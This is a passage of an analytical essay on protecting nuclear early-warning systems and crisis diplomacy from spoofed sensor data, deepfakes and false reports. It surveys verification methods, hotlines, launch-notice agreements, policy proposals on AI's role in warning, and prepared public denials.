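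People and cameras on the ground can sometimes check sensor data faster than a satellite can. The webcam in Odesa, for example, showed two NATO ships in port while false tracks placed them at sea. Pictures from the ground need checking too. Apple announced in September 2026 that its iPhone 18 Pro could sign photographs at the moment of capture. Sam Gregory welcomes the feature in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026). His human rights group, WITNESS, began building similar tools about fifteen years earlier, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as false. A signed photograph could help a witness answer that accusation, though it might still show a staged scene.

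Before counting a second source as confirmation, an analyst has to find out whether it made its own observation or merely repeated the first.

### What each method can catch

| Method | Spoofing | Tampering | Fabricated report | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature made at the sensor | No | Yes, after signing | Only if genuine data from that source is always signed | Under a second |
| Authenticated navigation data | Partly | No | No | Seconds to minutes |
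| C2PA record | No | Changes after signing | Only if genuine images from that source always have a record | Seconds |
| AI watermark | No | Only if the AI tool adds one and it survives | Only if the AI tool adds one and it survives | Seconds |
| Comparison with independent evidence | Yes, if the false signal does not reach the other source | Yes | Yes, if the event leaves evidence others can observe | Minutes for radar; hours or days for images |

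The quick technical checks are weakest against spoofing of a military sensor, and the main defence there is still a second sensor. Comparing data from different sources is the most general method, but it is often the slowest and works poorly for reports about intentions, such as a forged recording of a nuclear alert order. A digital signature would help expose such a forgery only if genuine orders carried one that the listener could check.

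### Who can carry out the checks

A government with its own satellites can choose what to photograph, compare the images with secret intelligence and control the signing keys. Other governments often depend on companies or allies, which may refuse to help in a crisis. Many are trying to reduce that dependence, and Vantor's chief executive, Dan Smoot, told Payload (2026) that the industry's biggest change was that countries wanted their own satellite services. Buying a satellite from a foreign company would give a country more control over what it photographs, but the country would still have to trust the satellite's hardware and software.

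Journalists can do much of the same work when satellite companies give them access to images. After the Sudanese city of el-Fasher fell, reporters used satellite images to verify atrocities while large amounts of AI-generated and miscaptioned material circulated, according to EBU's *Sudan's 'forgotten war' sparks fake viral content*. But companies can withdraw that access during a war. Planet Labs at first only delayed its images of the Iran war, but by April 2026 it was withholding all its Middle East images from the public at the US government's request, as GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) reports. It lifted the restrictions by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). Free images from public satellites were still available during the restrictions, but they are too coarse to show much damage to a single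 building.

Members of the public can look for a named source or check for a watermark, but few have the time or skill to compare satellite images. In practice they depend on journalists and officials, whose corrections may reach fewer people than the fake did.

A government that has established the truth may still struggle to persuade others. Publishing a secret satellite image could reveal what the satellite can do, as India's photograph of an S-400 revealed something about a sensitive weapon. Commercial images avoid that problem, but a country hostile to the United States might reject evidence from Vantor, which works closely with the US government, according to CJR, a journalism magazine. Rivals have less reason to reject the signed test-ban data, because they can all receive the same readings and check the signatures.

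## Crisis protocols for doubtful warnings

Technical checks can expose a false image, but they are often too slow for a missile warning and seldom reveal what a rival intends. A government that doubts a warning can also ask the other side. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Washington-Moscow hotline, a text link for urgent messages, after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis harder to end.

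In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war. Each must notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems or their communications, whenever the event could create a risk of nuclear war. No existing rule comes closer to covering fabricated warnings. It would apply to a spoofed radar echo or an intrusion into a warning network, but not clearly to a fake recording of a general, which is neither an unidentified object nor interference with a warning system. A government may also hesitate to report interference, because the report would reveal a weakness in its sensors to the country it suspects.

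### Agreements that still operate

| Arrangement | What it provides | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington-Moscow hotline, 1963 | Urgent messages between leaders | Working in June, according to Russia |
| US-Soviet accident agreement, 1971 | Notice of unidentified objects or interference with warning systems | No expiry date |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | A permanent link for treaty notices and other messages | Apparently still in use for launch notices |
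| US-Soviet launch agreement, 1988 | At least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches | Operating in August |
| Joint warning centre, agreed 1998 to 2000 | American and Russian officers sharing warning data | Never opened |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Notice of ballistic missile and space launches | 145 member states, not including China |
| Indian-Pakistani test agreement, 2005 | Notice of ballistic missile tests | Operating in August |
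| New START, 2010 | Limits on US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, with data exchange | Expired on 5 February |

*New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty's end left the two largest nuclear powers with no legally binding limits on deploying long-range nuclear weapons. Launch notices continued because the separate 1988 agreement covers them. Russia's foreign ministry said in August that it still sends them to the United States on a reciprocal basis, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT (*В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет*, 2026).

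Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, including data on the location and status of missiles and bombers. That exchange had stopped by June 2023, when the United States ended its part, according to TASS's *Russia, US to retain notifications on ICBM, SLBM launches under 1988 treaty* (2023). An analyst who sees a suspicious picture of Russian launchers on the move now has no current official list to compare it with.

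The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the US State Department and one in Russia's defence ministry, were designed to carry such notices. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), co-written by Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, describes how staff test the link with human contact every two hours and how the American centre immediately translates each incoming message and passes it to the agencies concerned. This routine traffic gives both sides confidence that a message on the link is authentic, which matters more now that software can imitate a voice.

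On 11 September 2001 the Pentagon's own link to the Russian military was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the risk reduction centre to tell Moscow that American forces had gone on higher alert and that this was "not directed at Russia". Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch, by contrast, went to the Russian foreign ministry and never reached the radar officers. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that a notice sent through the Russian centre would have arrived. That is plausible, since the centre belongs to the defence ministry, but the ministry would still have had to pass the notice to the right radar crew.

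Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to share missile warning data, and in June 2000 Clinton and Putin signed a plan for a joint warning centre in Moscow. American and Russian officers had already worked side by side in Colorado over New Year 2000, when both governments feared that computer date errors might disrupt their warning systems. But disputes over taxes and legal liability delayed the Moscow centre, relations worsened, and it never opened. The centre might have let a Russian officer worried about a rocket off Norway ask an American colleague directly what American satellites had detected, but it would have been much less help with a forged recording.

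Working hotlines are also of limited use if officials do not talk to each other. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov confirmed in June 2026 that the hotlines between Moscow and Washington still worked, according to Life.ru's *Горячие линии работают* (2026). Wang's *俄副外长：俄美无双边军控对话* (2026) reports that he said in October that the two countries had no arms control dialogue and that their officials met only occasionally, on the margins of international conferences. Kommersant's *Кушнер назвал необходимыми горячие линии между Россией и НАТО* (2026) reports that US envoy Jared Kushner called for emergency hotlines between Russia, NATO and Europe once the war in Ukraine is over. A Russian deputy foreign minister had said in February that military hotlines with NATO already existed.

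### Launch notices and an accidental missile

Launch notices let warning officers check an unexpected track against something other than their own sensors, namely a list of planned tests, if the launching state has announced the test in time. On 6 July 2026 China fired a ballistic missile from a submarine into the Pacific. AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026) reports an American complaint that China had given only a few hours' notice and too little detail.

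In August, 41 governments called for at least 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile launches, including the class of missile, the launch area and the direction (Finnish Foreign Ministry, *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, 2026). China rejected the statement. A report in Chinese state media, Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026), describes China's notices as goodwill, which implies that China could stop giving them. Russia's foreign ministry called the demands legally unfounded and said they were meant for countries without an agreement like Russia's with the United States.

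Existing rules leave gaps even for states that accept them. According to nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), the Hague Code sets no clear deadline for notices and does not firmly define which missiles it covers. Russia and China have their own agreement, as do India and Pakistan.

An accident on 9 March 2022 exposed the limits of the 2005 Indian-Pakistani agreement, which covers planned tests of ballistic missiles but not accidents with cruise missiles. During maintenance, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which crossed into Pakistan and came down near Mian Channu about seven minutes after launch. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's military announced the intrusion the next day, and India publicly admitted the accident the day after that. The two armies have a hotline, but Pakistan complained that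 India had failed to inform it immediately.

Modern Diplomacy cites India's accidental firing of a missile into Pakistan in March 2022 as an example of flawed detection, but the missile was real and Pakistan's air force tracked it. The main failure after the launch was that India said nothing for two days, leaving Pakistan to work out for itself whether the missile was an attack. A fake recording of an Indian commander ordering the launch would have been hard to disprove during that time. Pakistan did not retaliate, and relations were fairly calm at the time. The same silence would have been far more dangerous in May 2025, when the two countries were exchanging missile strikes.

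### Rules inside governments

A country can adopt some safeguards without an agreement with a rival. After a simulated attack appeared on live screens in 1979, NORAD moved its software tests to a separate site. After a chip failed in 1980, it stopped testing its communication lines with messages formatted like attack reports and added a code that reveals whether a message has changed in transit.

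These repairs fixed faults that had already caused an alarm, while a fail-safe review looks for faults in advance by examining how an accident, an intruder or a false warning could lead to the use of a nuclear weapon. A committee led by the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick completed one for the US Defense Department in 1992, and Congress ordered another in a defence law passed in 2021. Such reviews are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly they covered fabricated data.

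Most diplomacy about AI has concerned who decides to launch. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan points out that this consensus is not binding. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States had made a broader pledge to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The word "informing" could extend the pledge to warning data, although the document does not mention AI. An American draft of a wider declaration on military AI contained similar language, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

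In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, although several nuclear-armed states voted against it. *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (The Moscow Times, 2026) cites a press report that in November 2026 the three countries were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. Their presidents then met in Shenzhen. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won, which is a much more general commitment than a restriction on AI.

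Keeping a human in control would not stop a leader who believed a false warning from ordering a launch. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls human control necessary but insufficient, and notes that governments have no agreed definitions or means of holding one another to it. Herbert Lin (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a talk to the Pugwash movement, asks what it would mean if a president's only information came from screens driven by a language model.

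### More time to decide

Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, wants nuclear states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. If leaders had ruled out launching before a nuclear explosion, a false alarm alone could not lead them to fire. According to Pavel Podvig, Russia's standard procedure is to wait for an explosion, which would have been a safeguard in 1995 and perhaps in 1983. Such a policy would have made less difference to what American forces did in 1979 and 1980, when fighters took off and bomber crews started their engines as precautions. A government that planned to absorb the first strike might be even more anxious to get its bombers off the ground.

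The strongest objection to waiting is that missiles in fixed silos, and the leaders who control them, might not survive. Defenders of launch on warning argue that the option deters an attack on the silos, because the attacker could not be sure any missiles would still be there. This argument is weaker for the United States, whose submarines at sea could retaliate even if every silo were lost, than for a country that keeps few or no nuclear-armed submarines on patrol. A rival would also find it hard to trust a promise to wait, because a leader could reverse it in minutes without any movement visible to satellites.

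Lin suggests gaining time by restricting weapons instead of launch policies, for example by banning anti-satellite weapons, submarine missiles that fly unusually low and so arrive sooner, and weapons that strike the ground from space. A few extra minutes could matter a great deal, judging by how many more submarine missile alarms than land-based ones go unresolved in Barrett's fault-tree model. But the bans would require negotiation, and Washington and Moscow are not holding arms control talks. The bans would also do little to lengthen missile flights between India and Pakistan, which are short mainly because the countries are neighbours.

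### Confirmation from independent sources

A government could treat a warning as confirmed only when two sources that cannot share a fault agree. Lin's argument that AI cannot solve the "test tape" problem is a reason to look outside the system. In this kind of error, which is commonly blamed for the 1979 alarm, software inside the command system would receive data that looked like an attack and would need outside information to recognise it as a test. In 1979 that information came from satellites and radars whose data reached officers by other lines.

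A rule requiring the same comparison before any alert might have kept bomber crews out of their aircraft in June 1980. A similar rule could have stopped officials from counting the *Maddox*'s sonar as confirmation of its radar in August 1964, because the sonar sounds came from the ship's own turns.

Shaw and colleagues, who interviewed 32 experts, say commercial technology could increase confidence in warnings. But more satellites would help only if their data reached officers separately.

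Stricter confirmation raises the risk of missed or late warnings, and a determined attacker could increase that risk. If a rival knew that officers would wait for a radar to confirm what a satellite had detected, it could try to disable the radar first. Confirmation of a missile from a nearby submarine may also come too late to be useful.

### Labels on AI-derived claims

Shanahan wants US national security leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear planning. The Federation of American Scientists recommends independent review and audit logs for AI systems close to nuclear command. Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on such tools and submit to independent audits.

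One example is the false report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026. If the sentence about nuclear parts had been labelled as a chatbot's reading of a cargo list, an officer might have asked to see the list before aircraft took off. An audit log would have helped only investigators, after the event.

Labeling a claim as AI-produced doesn't show whether it is true. As AI becomes routine, nearly every report could carry a label, and readers would stop noticing. While labels are still rare, they might make officers reject accurate reports, much as the warnings in Ternovski's experiments led viewers to doubt a genuine video. A label on each important statement, with a link to the original intercept or document, would be more useful than a general notice on the cover. But analysts would have to spend time adding these links, and they use AI largely to save time. The label could also disappear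 when someone copies the claim into a summary. Shanahan already expects AI output to feed into nuclear planning without attribution.

### AI in early warning

Some experts would go further and keep AI away from the most important judgements. Shanahan considers today's language models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions, and thinks some uses may need to be banned outright. Kimball proposes automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation.

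A ban on AI in early warning would aim to prevent a new kind of error, since AI caused none of the missile alarms from 1960 to 2018. The main objection is practical. Lin thinks verifiable agreements on AI in nuclear command are unlikely, because civilian companies drive the technology, inspectors could not check compliance, and governments disagree about what counts as AI. He adds that nuclear command has never been fully isolated from other systems. A country could keep AI out of its warning computers and still receive a false claim from an AI tool used in ordinary intelligence work, as happened with the Chinese ship.

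Other experts think AI could reduce the risk. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) argues that because software can recognise patterns faster than people, it could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. Agahi describes one possible check that would compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, and another that would look for unusual readings that point to a faulty sensor. The first might have raised doubts about the sunlight that Soviet satellites detected in 1983. The second, applied to the data lines, could probably have caught the random numbers of 1980. Neither would necessarily have caught the 1979 simulation, which was designed to resemble an attack.

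How much time AI could save is less certain. Lin expects only a marginal benefit for attack warning, because physics limits how early a sensor can detect a missile. In the Cold War sequence Himal described, even instant analysis could have saved at most two and a half minutes at this step. But saving that much would roughly double the time Lewis thinks a President has to decide.

The extra minutes would be wasted if officers spent them working out why the software had raised an alarm. Messmer acknowledges that neural networks' reasoning is hard to explain and that very little data from nuclear crises exists to train them on. A system trained on peacetime data may therefore misread a crisis, when leaders would need it most. Lin lists conditions that make AI less risky, including that a person has enough time to review its output and that operators can switch it off without losing the rest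 of the system. A tool that checks sensors for faults every day could meet both conditions, but one that judges within seconds whether an attack is under way would probably leave too little time for review.

### Asking a rival about suspect material

India and Pakistan have no channel for checking suspect media with each other, according to an article in Modern Diplomacy. The article proposes a hotline for reporting possible deepfakes, joint fact-checking and shared technical standards, perhaps under a body both countries belong to, such as the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. Gottemoeller and Zhukov recommend the risk reduction centres as a model for other nuclear states.

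Such a channel would have been most clearly useful in May 2025, when a Pakistani commander seemed to declare a nuclear alert in a recording. India could have asked Pakistan whether the recording was genuine. A quick enquiry could also have stopped Pakistan's defence minister from threatening Israel over a false news story in 2016, although the two countries have no diplomatic relations and would have needed a go-between.

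A rival's answer is useful only if it can be trusted. Pakistan would have denied the recording if it was fake, and might well have denied it if it was real, so India would have learned little from the denial alone. The denial would have been more informative if Pakistan had also offered something India could check, such as an invitation to watch a particular base by satellite. Asking also has a drawback, because it shows the rival what the asking state has intercepted and what it fears.

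Callers can be impersonated too. In November 2008, two days after gunmen began attacking Mumbai, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, with war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. India denied that the minister had made the call, while Pakistani officials insisted at first that it had come from an Indian government number. The caller raised the alert level of a nuclear-armed state's forces without generative AI, and a cloned voice would make a similar call more convincing. The call did not use a dedicated hotline. On a text link that staff test every few hours, an impostor would also need access to the equipment. For ordinary calls, officials can call back on a number they already have before acting on a threat.

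Finally, the rival may not answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. A leader might refuse in order to show anger, or because nobody has yet decided what to say. Permanent staff who exchange routine messages are more likely to answer, but they would still need senior approval to reply about a nuclear alert.

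### Prepared public denials

Governments can also prepare for the public's reaction. The Federation of American Scientists recommends crisis communication protocols as part of its plans for cases where prevention fails. Modern Diplomacy reports that Pakistan's official crisis communication procedures include no way to quickly detect and act against deepfakes.

Hawaii's false alert in 2018 is the strongest argument for preparing corrections in advance. The correction took 38 minutes, and a message already written and approved could have gone out much sooner. Ukraine's air force responded better to the false radiation alerts of November 2026, using a separate channel, Telegram, to deny them. A prepared denial would have helped Pakistan less in March 2022, because only India could explain why the missile had launched.

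A government that rushes to contradict every alarming report will eventually contradict an accurate one, and people who believe the denial might leave their shelters during an attack. Hackers could also issue a false denial if they had the kind of access that Karachi's port blamed for its false report of an Indian strike. A denial is therefore safer if officials release it only after the warning centre has confirmed that its sensors are working and show no attack, and if it appears on several official channels that do not share a password or an operator.
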